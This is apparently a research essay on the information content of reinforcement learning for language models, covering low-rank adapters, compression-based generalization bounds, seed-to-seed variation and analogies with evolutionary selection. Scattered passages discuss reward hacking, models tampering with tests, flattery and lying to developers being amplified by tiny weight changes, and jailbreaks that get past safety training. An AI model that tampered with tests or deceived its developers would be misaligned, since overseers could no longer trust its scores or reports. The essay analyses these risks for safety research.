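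Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to involve a switch of this kind. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models before and after such training, giving both versions the same preceding text at every position. They differ most in the first few tokens of an answer, where training has made certain openings more likely. After that the divergence drops sharply. By the chain rule in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the divergence for a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each token:

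$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\bigr].$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the original and trained models' probabilities for token $t$, given the tokens before it, and the average is over text generated by the trained model. If training changes only the probabilities of the opening tokens, those tokens account for the entire divergence, even when the new opening leads to a completely different solution.

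### Bits per token and bits per episode

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the signal in pretraining and reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so a token of pretraining text can supply at most about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the model also uses context to predict the token, which leaves about 3 bits.

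In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an episode of a long software task takes about a million tokens, which would reduce this to less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that information per unit of computing drops overall by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

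Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the signal contains. A score with many levels could supply more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since some of those in pretraining text encode details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He hypothesizes that the shortage of bits limits breadth, so reinforcement learning would make models very good at the tasks developers choose but give them fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did.

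Even one bit per episode is a maximum. If a model passes with probability $p$, the result of an attempt supplies on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is the surprise of a pass and the surprise of a failure, each weighted by how often it happens. If the task has only one right answer, showing the model that answer supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits instead.

| Pass rate | Bits from the result of one attempt | Bits from seeing the right answer |
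|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success supplies 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure supplies only about 0.015 bits. This is one reason developers often train a model on worked examples before they start rewarding it.

A small experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, shows the difference in a toy problem. A simple network had to learn one number between 1 and $N$. When it saw the number, it needed two episodes whatever the size of $N$. When it learned only whether its guess was right, it needed 19 episodes for $N=10$, 129 for $N=100$ and 599 for $N=500$. A third version rewarded guesses for being close, and it did far worse even though this supplies more information per episode. It took 7,004 episodes for $N=10$ and had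 not succeeded after 10,000 for $N=100$, apparently because the network got stuck on guesses that earned partial credit. The experimenter also tried the comparison on a language model, but only 3 of 120 runs converged, so the result shows little about large models.

### What a policy gradient can learn from an episode

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at that AI company, turns the one-bit estimate into a proof. In a basic policy gradient, the update from one episode is

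$$G=S\,A,$$

where $S$ is the gradient of the log probability of the model's output and $A$ is the output's advantage over the average. Suppose someone knows the history of the run so far and wants to learn about the reward function $R$ from the update. The factor $S$ is no help by itself, because the model generated the output before anyone scored it. Only $A$ depends on $R$. The information that $G$ provides about $R$ therefore cannot exceed the entropy of $A$:

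$$I(G;R)\le H(A)\le\log_2 B,$$

where $B$ is the number of distinguishable values that $A$ can take. For a pass/fail score this is one bit, whether the output has ten tokens or a million, and whatever the size of the model. The argument resembles Hledík and colleagues' limit, in which a population gains no more information than selection puts into the choice of parents.

The proof covers only policy gradients. A model also trained to predict what its environment will do next could learn much more from each episode.

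The proof also limits only the information an update carries about the reward function. The update contains far more than one bit, since $S$ has an entry for every weight and depends on every token of the output. If a model solves a problem in a boastful tone, the reward supplies one bit, but the update reinforces the boasting along with the solution. Over many episodes, the reinforcement of a habit unrelated to success should cancel out, because the habit is as common in failures as in successes.

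Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much of this extra content ends up in the weights. They trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 three-digit additions, either by showing it the answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding correct answers with GRPO. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They then measured how much better the model predicted its training answers than comparable new ones, and subtracted the same gap for models trained on other additions. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. GRPO stored some because the model usually produced the right answer by itself, and rewarding an answer reinforces all its digits.

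In a second task, Tan and colleagues planted secret codes that the model could not work out. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit codes. GRPO stored no information about either. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses and matched the code at most 10 times. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so there were no correct guesses to reward.

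### Small adapters

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of weights should be able to hold it. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses

$$W'=W+\gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in $B$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192.

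When Llama-3.1-8B was trained by reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, given a suitable learning rate. Adapters of various ranks also matched full training with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, including on competition problems kept out of training. But in supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset was large enough.

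The arithmetic fits these results. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for the model has about 3 million parameters, and Tan and colleagues found that adapters can store 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter when trained to memorise random tokens. The adapter can therefore store roughly 20 times as many bits as the rewards could supply. Thinking Machines makes the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained on 5.3 million episodes, which gives at most 5.3 million bits.

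Ordinary training can make a large change to the weights even when a small adapter would work about as well. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that training all the weights of models that control robots gave a success rate of 94.1% on one set of tasks. Cutting the resulting change down to rank 64 lowered this to 87.0%, yet adapters that had low rank from the start did about as well as full training. Their weight changes were almost entirely unlike those from full training. Evidently, many different changes can produce similar scores, and some are much simpler than the change full training produces.

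Rank is also a poor guide to how much information a weight change contains. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that, by one common count, a change from supervised fine-tuning had 97% of the maximum rank, while pure noise had 99.6%. A developer who looked only at rank could mistake a small adjustment buried in noise for an extensive change to the model.

The size of an adapter can affect how much a model's behaviour changes. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) reports that rank-256 adapters shifted the entropy of models' outputs up to three times as much as rank-8 adapters. Some of the extra change was harmful because noisy updates pushed models towards short, repetitive answers.

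### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works much better than a comparison of raw bits would suggest. Models often improve substantially within a few hundred steps, even though the rewards make up a tiny share of all the information they have received.

One explanation is that the bits from reward are more relevant to the task. Most of the information in pretraining text is about which words people used, and only a little of it helps a model repair a program, whereas a pass or fail on a repaired program is entirely about whether the repair worked. On this view, reinforcement learning only makes a small, targeted correction to skills the model learned in pretraining. That would also explain why reward alone is so bad at teaching a language from scratch, which takes a great many bits.

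*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about supervised training. Nothing in a worked solution marks which of its features matter, so the model has to imitate the solution's phrasing as well as its reasoning. With rewards, the features that matter correlate with success, and the rest average out over repeated samples.

This averaging is far from perfect in practice. The robot study estimates that sampling noise dominates each update, and that a batch would have to be about six times as large for the signal to match the noise. The reward may be relevant, but turning it into a change in the weights adds a lot of noise. The argument also assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. If a model can pass by tampering with the test, the bit directs training toward tampering just as accurately.

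### A few changed tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for the correction in the outputs. They took four pairs of models, each an original and a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had the originals solve 500 mathematics problems. At every token, they checked whether the trained version would have chosen a different one, and found that it would have at only 1% to 4% of positions. In nearly all of these cases, its choice was among the original model's top five, and on average it ranked about second. The two models disagreed where the original was least certain, with an entropy 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

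Akgül and colleagues then had the original model generate text, but replaced its token with the trained version's wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained version's accuracy exactly, as expected, because both models always output their most likely token and the procedure therefore copied the trained version's answer word for word. The informative result is that so few replacements were needed. Random replacements from the original model's top 20 tokens did not help.

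They also trained adapters to imitate the trained models, using text from just 100 problems. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the models and matched their accuracy. But 0.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 20 million parameters, which could hold tens of millions of bits. The experiment shows that the change can fit in an adapter, but not how much smaller the change could be.

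Counting changed tokens can miss shifts in a model's dispositions, because it registers a change only when a different token becomes the most likely one. If training raised the chance that a model begins to tamper with a test from one in a million to one in ten, the most likely token would stay the same and the count would be zero, but the KL divergence at that position would be about 1.5 bits.

### Thirteen parameters

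Morris and colleagues tried to find out how small a weight change can be. Even a rank-1 adapter needs thousands of parameters for each matrix, so they devised a smaller kind, TinyLoRA:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Bigr)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original weights and represent the directions in which $W$ acts most strongly. The matrices $P_i$ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Many parts of the network can share them, so there may be only a handful, each of which changes the whole network in an arbitrary but fixed way.

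Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters and to 95% with 120. A single parameter added about 4 points. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed at least a million to work well.

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, one per attempt. The weights kept no more than 208 of those bits, which was enough to correct more than half of the model's errors.

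How impressive this is depends on the starting point. Morris and colleagues also trained the same model on harder problems, and there they list its original accuracy on GSM8K as 88.2%, which leaves little to gain. The other tests are more telling:

| Parameters trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
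| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Thirteen parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the average improvement from full training, and 196 gave 87%.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Their other results fit this. Larger models, which store more knowledge, needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, training could have worked partly by helping the models recall answers rather than reason better. All the tests were in mathematics.

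Other tasks can also have short descriptions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) looks for the shortest program that adapts a pretrained model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where none of the unadapted models scored above 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller OLMo model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. Models reached their best scores for following varied instructions with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits. Those programs are still tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data, but their size suggests that a broad change in behaviour may take many more bits to describe than a narrow one.

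### Guarantees from compression

A short description also provides evidence that a model has learned something general. If a weight change fits in $C$ bits, it is one of at most $2^C$ possibilities. For any one of them, the probability that its accuracy on $m$ random training prompts exceeds its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens for any of them is therefore at most $2^Ce^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, which becomes small once $\varepsilon$ is somewhat larger than

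$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}.$$

A change that is short compared with the number of prompts cannot have done well just by memorising them.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to Qwen3.5-4B. They used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with an ordinary adapter for each of four subjects. They then trained a student to imitate each teacher token by token, using TinyLoRA with 16 parameters at each of 249 places in the network, and rounded each of the 3,984 parameters to one of five values. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), an account of the same work by the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, gives a target of a few kilobytes. The final sizes were all under one kilobyte, from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for writing database queries.

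The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Depending on the subject, their accuracy on new prompts of the same kind is above the original model's by at least 9 to 51 percentage points, with 95% confidence. These lower bounds on accuracy are 6 to 11 points below the accuracy the students showed. For mathematics, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 prompts, the formula above accounts for 7.7 points of that gap.

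The largest gain was in database queries, where accuracy rose from about 4% for the original model to about 64% for the student. Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format, since an answer counted only if the model put it inside particular tags. A model can learn to do that with very few bits.

Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the other three subjects, using separate labelled problems. In nine of the twelve combinations, the student did better than the original model. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge by 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered it on mathematics by 4 points. These results are some evidence against a strong form of Ord's hypothesis about breadth, although all four subjects reward careful answers in a required format.

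The guarantee has two gaps as evidence about dispositions. It covers only prompts drawn from the same source as the training prompts, whereas a disposition matters most in situations that training left out. It also covers only the score, so if a student passed programming tests by exploiting a flaw in them, the theorem would guarantee that it keeps exploiting the flaw. The compressed student need not share the teacher's other tendencies, because the researchers compared only their accuracy. A teacher might have learned to flatter users, a habit that takes another thousand bits to describe, and the student's size need not include those bits.

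### New structure and old tendencies

The evidence on planted codes most clearly shows what a shortage of bits prevents. The model did not learn a two-digit code, which contains only 6.6 bits, even though the run had tens of thousands of rewarded or unrewarded attempts. The model almost never produced the code, so reward could not specify it. A disposition that required an elaborate new set of beliefs and plans would face the same obstacle on a much larger scale, unless the model could reach it through steps that each earned reward.

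Amplifying a tendency that the model already has takes far fewer bits than adding a new one. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 0.1% of its answers, and one internal number controls how often. Changing that number can raise the share to 99.9%. This shifts the outputs by about 10 bits on every prompt, but describing the change may take only a few bits, however complicated the shortcuts are. Pretraining text includes flattery, fraud and fictional machines that deceive their makers, so a pretrained model already contains detailed patterns for many kinds of bad behaviour. A weight change of 26 bytes therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's character has stayed the same.

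Many bits of reward do not guarantee that training specifies an AI's goals. Zhu and colleagues trained each of their teacher models on 102,400 episodes. At up to one bit per episode, the rewards could have supplied about a thousand times the 100 bits that Doomimir, in *The Standard Analogy*, supposed an AI's goals might need. But rewards cannot distinguish between goals that earn the same score, so a hundred thousand passes and failures in arithmetic may provide almost no information about whether a model would lie to its developer.

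The limit on new structure is also higher in long runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's ceiling of 5.3 million bits is about 660 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a long novel. Training can also build on its own results, because each success it reinforces makes related outputs more common, including some that may have been too rare to sample before. Evolution produced eyes this way, through many small changes that were each useful at the time. How much reinforcement learning can add this way depends on whether the intermediate steps earn reward, which a bit count doesn't measure.

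## Differences too small for selection, and what repeated training runs can show

### Signal and noise in a training step

When an allele's advantage is well below $1/N_e$, whether it spreads depends on chance. If training has a similar threshold, some differences in loss or reward are too small to affect the finished model, and traits that depend on them will vary by chance between runs.

The nearest counterpart in machine learning is the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) introduced in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* to predict how many examples a developer can usefully process at once. The gradient of a mini-batch of $B$ examples differs from the true gradient $G$, the average over all the data, by an error that shrinks as the batch grows. If $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of single examples' gradients, added up over all the weights,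 the simple form of the noise scale is

$$B_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

The expected squared error of a batch's gradient is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, so the squared ratio of signal to noise is $B/B_{\text{simple}}$. With a noise scale of a million tokens and a batch of 250,000, the squared ratio is one quarter, so the error is typically twice as long as the true gradient. In McCandlish and colleagues' simplified model, the best step along the batch's gradient lowers the loss by only a fifth as much as the best step along the true gradient would.

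For an allele, the squared ratio of selection to drift in one generation is roughly $N_es^2$. Batch size therefore corresponds to effective population size, and the noise scale to $1/s^2$.

Over many steps the two cases come apart. Selection has only about $N_e$ generations to act before drift eliminates one allele or the other, whereas a weight never disappears from a network. Suppose the slope of the loss along one weight is $g$, and single examples vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $T$ steps, the squared ratio of steady to random movement is

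$$\frac{TB\,g^2}{\sigma^2},$$

and $TB$ is simply the number of examples processed. A slope one thousandth as large as the noise in single examples needs about a million examples to outweigh that noise, whatever the batch size. Training for longer therefore lowers the threshold, as long as the slope stays the same.

The noise scale is also a single number for the whole network, so it can't show whether a particular disposition is above the threshold. For a property $x$, the signal is the overlap $\nabla x\cdot G$, and the noise is how much that overlap varies between batches. This noise can be strong in one direction and absent in another, as in nostalgebraist's example with two weights.

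Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale in 433 training runs for *OpenGNS*. It reached about a million tokens in language models, and changed by nearly a factor of ten when they made the learning rate 8 or 16 times larger. But it followed similar paths in well-tuned runs, and models of different sizes had similar noise scales once they reached the same loss. The noise scale is less reliable as a practical guide. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that it underestimated the largest harmless batch by several orders of magnitude for two OLMo language models. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, and language models meet neither condition.

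### Neutral networks and flat directions

Some genetic changes have no effect on fitness. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that produce the same traits and are connected by single mutations. (The term is unrelated to neural networks.) For example, the DNA triplets CTT and CTA both code for the amino acid leucine, so a mutation from one to the other leaves the protein unchanged. But it changes which amino acids the next mutation can produce. One further mutation can turn CTT into a code for histidine but not glutamine, and the reverse is true for CTA. Biologists call such hidden differences cryptic variation. In experiments with RNA enzymes, populations that had built up cryptic variation adapted several times faster to a new chemical task.

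Neural networks have flat directions, along which the weights can move without changing the loss. The earlier circuit with contribution $c=ab$ has one, because doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves $c$ the same. But this rescaling affects later training, because gradient descent changes $c$ at a rate proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 when both weights are 1 and 4.25 when they are 2 and ½. Trained networks typically have a few steep directions and a great many nearly flat ones.

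In a 2026 post on coalitional Darwinism, a theory of how competing replicators combine into individuals, Fruit of Preterition argues that most directions of change are effectively neutral in both evolution and training. Both processes should then drift wherever differences are too small for selection to act on, until they reach regions flat enough that drifting does little harm.

The circuit shows that gradient descent need not wander. Suppose its output is right on average, but each batch pushes $c$ up or down by a random amount $\varepsilon$. With step size $\eta$, a step adds $\eta\varepsilon b$ to $a$ and $\eta\varepsilon a$ to $b$, so

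$$a^2-b^2\;\longrightarrow\;(a^2-b^2)(1-\eta^2\varepsilon^2).$$

If the steps are small, the imbalance between the weights shrinks whichever way the batch pushes them, whereas random mutations would sometimes increase it. Gradient descent moves steadily to the flattest place, where small changes to the weights affect $c$ least. In doing so, it removes the imbalance that would have let the circuit change faster later.

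### Selection for selectability

Fruit of Preterition also suggests that evolution favours lineages whose mutations are useful, which it calls selection for selectability. For example, an environment might switch between two states every 1,000 generations. One lineage needs three rare mutations to readapt, while another needs a single common one and readapts 100 generations sooner. If being poorly adapted lowers fitness by 5%, the second lineage has an average fitness advantage of 0.5%.

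Noise could help such a lineage survive in the meantime. If flexibility lowers an individual's fitness by 0.01% but eventually gives its lineage a 1% advantage, the threshold implies that drift outweighs that loss in populations below 10,000, while selection can act on the benefit in populations above 100. Fruit of Preterition describes this calculation as heuristic and claims only that such effects can exist in principle.

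A commenter objected that selection for selectability is not a major force in most organisms. Genetic changes that make later variation more useful usually spread because they are beneficial in themselves. In sexual species, recombination also tends to separate a gene that improves variation from the useful variants it helped produce. The commenter allowed for exceptions in asexual organisms under strong selection, which may be the closest parallel to machine learning.

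In reply, the author agreed that evolution rarely favours future adaptability when it reduces present fitness. The proposal was about features that barely reduce fitness now, such as spare copies of a gene, which can later mutate to serve a new purpose. That is a much weaker claim, and biologists have good examples of it.

Even the weaker claim is hard to apply to training, because the argument depends on lineages that compete for many generations, and a training run contains only one lineage. Developers may create some of this competition when they keep the models that are easiest to train further. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) suggests a different connection by treating generalisation as a fundamental part of evolvability. It contrasts a neural system that recognises only the outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general. A general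 solution can help immediately as well as later, so it could arise without any selection for adaptability.

### Measuring selection by repeating a run

If chance determines some of a model's traits, a single training run can't show which traits the objective produced. Hledík and colleagues' definition of accumulated information suggests comparing repeated runs. They describe information as inversely related to how differently a sequence could have evolved under identical conditions, and training is much easier to repeat than evolution.

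A researcher could train many models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their initial weights and the order of their data, and train a comparison set the same way but without the objective of interest. The researcher would then test every model for some trait, such as tampering with tests in more than one trial in ten, and calculate the KL divergence between the two sets. This procedure is extrapolated from the biologists' definition and is not an established method.

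Suppose 50% of the comparison runs and 95% of the trained runs have the trait. The objective has then contributed

$$0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.50}+0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.50}\approx0.71\text{ bits}.$$

The answer would be one bit if every trained run had it, and zero if half of them did, even if training had completely changed every model in other ways.

With only 20 runs in each set, the estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.36 bits. One more trained run with the trait would raise the estimate from 0.71 bits to 1, and one fewer would lower it to 0.53. Even if the objective had no effect, chance differences between the sets would produce an estimate of about 0.07 bits on average. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 bits would require about 1,000 runs in each set.

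Rare traits are harder still. If none of 20 comparison runs has the trait, the formula gives infinity, but the true rate could easily be 10%. Researchers rarely have even 20 runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment after reward hacking, compares groups of four or five reinforcement learning runs. It counts each run as one observation, because counting repeated tests of the same model separately would understate the variation between runs. There are only 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than about 0.008.

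The choice of comparison set can matter more than the number of runs. In this invented example, 95% of the trained runs have the trait throughout:

| Comparison set | Share with the trait | Information from the objective |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 3.8 bits |
| Same tasks, random rewards | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| Same tasks, rewards only for following the answer format | 90% | 0.02 bits |

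The three answers are all correct, but they address different questions. The first includes everything that training did, while the last isolates what the objective added beyond teaching the format. Biologists have a more natural comparison, because mutation and drift continue when selection stops. In gradient descent, the noise comes from the objective. Removing the objective stops the weights from moving, so the researcher has to replace it with something else.

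The closest experiment is in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, where Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a small Qwen model with random weights and trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 models scored around 25% or better.

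Someone who trained a single model at the 10% mixture could have concluded either that the data taught the format or that it didn't, when the objective had changed the odds of learning the format. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate KL divergence from runs without the objective, but their data show the kind of shift it would measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links similar all-or-nothing differences between seeds to whether a model has learned the attention patterns that a task needs.

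### What varies from seed to seed

Researchers studied this problem before modern language models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. Its simplest example is an epidemic, where early case counts show how fast infections are growing, but not how infectious the disease is or how long people stay infectious. Infections initially grow at the same rate whether each infected person infects 0.4 people a day for 5 days or 0.25 people a day for 20 days. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first scenario and 48% in the second. The same study found that neural networks trained identically except for their random seeds could score alike on ordinary tests but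 differ on stress tests, which measure behaviour outside the training conditions.

Language models show a similar contrast between traits that training targets and traits it doesn't. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and the length of their reasoning hardly varied. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Three runs are enough to show that the seed matters, but too few to measure its effect precisely. The study's estimate of the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 percentage points, has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

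In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between models' predictions for the same text, using five seeds at each of several sizes up to 410 million parameters. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, the models grew less alike even though all of them were improving. The larger models later became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. On rare tokens, the models finished further apart than they were before training. A noise threshold could help explain this, because a rare token appears in few examples and so provides little signal.

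However, *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

The largest of these studies of safety behaviour is Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models with a billion parameters from 25 pretraining datasets, with three seeds for each, and gave every model the same safety training twice, producing 150 models. They then measured how often each one failed to refuse each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, and how closely these failures matched between models:

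| What the two models shared | Correlation of their failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Which prompts got past a model's safety training therefore depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data. Data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation, though this estimate is imprecise. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. The resulting models' failures correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware calculates can change the course of a run.

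These results complicate the repeated-run measure. Runs that start from one pretrained model may agree because of their shared ancestry rather than the objective. A comparison set with the same starting point removes that influence from the estimate, but the estimate then applies only to that pretrained model. Testing whether the objective would have the same effect on other pretrained models requires new pretraining runs, which are far more expensive.

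Even the later stages can vary enough to obscure the effect of the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested how strongly models' actions depended on their reasoning after training with each of two rewards. With a reward for accuracy, three seeds gave scores of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. With a reward for faithful reasoning, they gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The second reward looks better on average, but only by 0.056, and the accuracy runs alone span 0.18. Comparing one run of each could therefore have favoured either reward.

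### Traits that later training stops rewarding

Populations lose traits that selection no longer maintains. Fish in dark caves have evolved to be blind, partly because mutations that damage their eyes no longer reduce their fitness. Training has no constant supply of mutations, so a model can lose a trait only if something else changes the weights the trait depends on.

Weight decay is one such influence, but it is often slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000. A weight that the objective no longer supports takes about 69,000 steps to halve. The contribution of the circuit $c=ab$ halves in about 35,000 steps because both of its weights shrink. A later training run of 2,400 steps would weaken it by only about 5%.

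As long as the objective favors keeping a weight away from zero, the gradient pushes against weight decay, and eventually the two balance. The weight then stops changing, even though the objective acts on it at every step. Similarly, selection can keep removing harmful mutations from a population that no longer changes.

Later training can remove a trait much faster if its gradient points partly against the trait's gradient. Machine learning researchers call the sudden loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. A comment in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists it among the parallels between evolution and AI. The outcomes are similar, but random damage is enough to ruin an unused eye, while a model can forget because training pushes it away from the old behaviour. A trait can also survive without any reward, as general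 knowledge did under GRPO in Hoy and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can try to preserve a model's earlier dispositions by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by penalising KL divergence from the earlier model. The penalty acts directly only on the prompts used in the new training, so a disposition that appears in other situations may still change.

The repeated-run measure could track such losses. If both sets of runs went through the same later training, and the share of models with the trait fell from 95% to 80% in one set but stayed at 50% in the comparison set, the information would drop from 0.71 to 0.28 bits. If the share in the comparison set rose to 80% too, the information would be zero, even though most models still had the trait.

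## Traits that change because they are linked to the rewarded one

Training can also change a trait it never rewarded or penalised, if that trait is linked to one it does reward. Biologists call this a correlated response, and they can predict its size when they know how strong the link is.

### Lande's equation

The same genes often affect several traits. If some of the genes that deepen a plant's roots also lengthen its stem, selection for deep roots will produce taller plants. In the G-matrix, the diagonal entries are the heritable variances of the traits, and the other entries are the covariances that measure such links. Lande's equation uses the matrix to predict how far the average of each trait moves in one generation:

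$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf z}=\mathbf G\,\boldsymbol\beta.$$

Each entry in the selection gradient $\boldsymbol\beta$ is the rise in relative fitness per unit of one trait when the other traits are held constant. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) therefore defines the entries as partial regression coefficients.

Suppose root depth and stem height each have a heritable variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5. Selection acts on root depth with a gradient of 0.4 and ignores height. Then

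$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Roots deepen by 0.4 units and stems lengthen by 0.2, although stem height does not affect fitness. A breeder could hold height constant by selecting against it with a gradient of −0.2, but roots would then deepen by only 0.3, because selecting for shorter stems also makes roots shallower.

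The equation is an approximation. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, notes that the single-trait version relies on the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe, having a bell-shaped distribution. Selection also changes the G-matrix over time, partly by reducing genetic variation.

### Telling direct selection from indirect

A biologist in the field usually sees only which plants left offspring. The simplest summary is the selection differential $S$, which is the parents' average trait value, weighted by number of offspring, minus the average for the whole generation. If all the variation in the example is heritable, the differentials are 0.4 for root depth and 0.2 for height. From these numbers alone, selection seems to favour tall plants.

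Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold solved this in 1983 by regressing relative fitness on all the measured traits at once. In effect, the regression compares plants that have equally deep roots but different heights. With $\mathbf P$ as the table of variances and covariances of the traits as measured, the result is

$$\boldsymbol\beta=\mathbf P^{-1}\mathbf S.$$

In the example, $\mathbf P$ equals $\mathbf G$, and the gradient is (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4)/0.75 = 0 for height and (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.75 = 0.4 for root depth. The regression therefore recovers the true pressures. Breeders can also run the calculation in reverse to infer past selection from changes in a crop, as *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* does.

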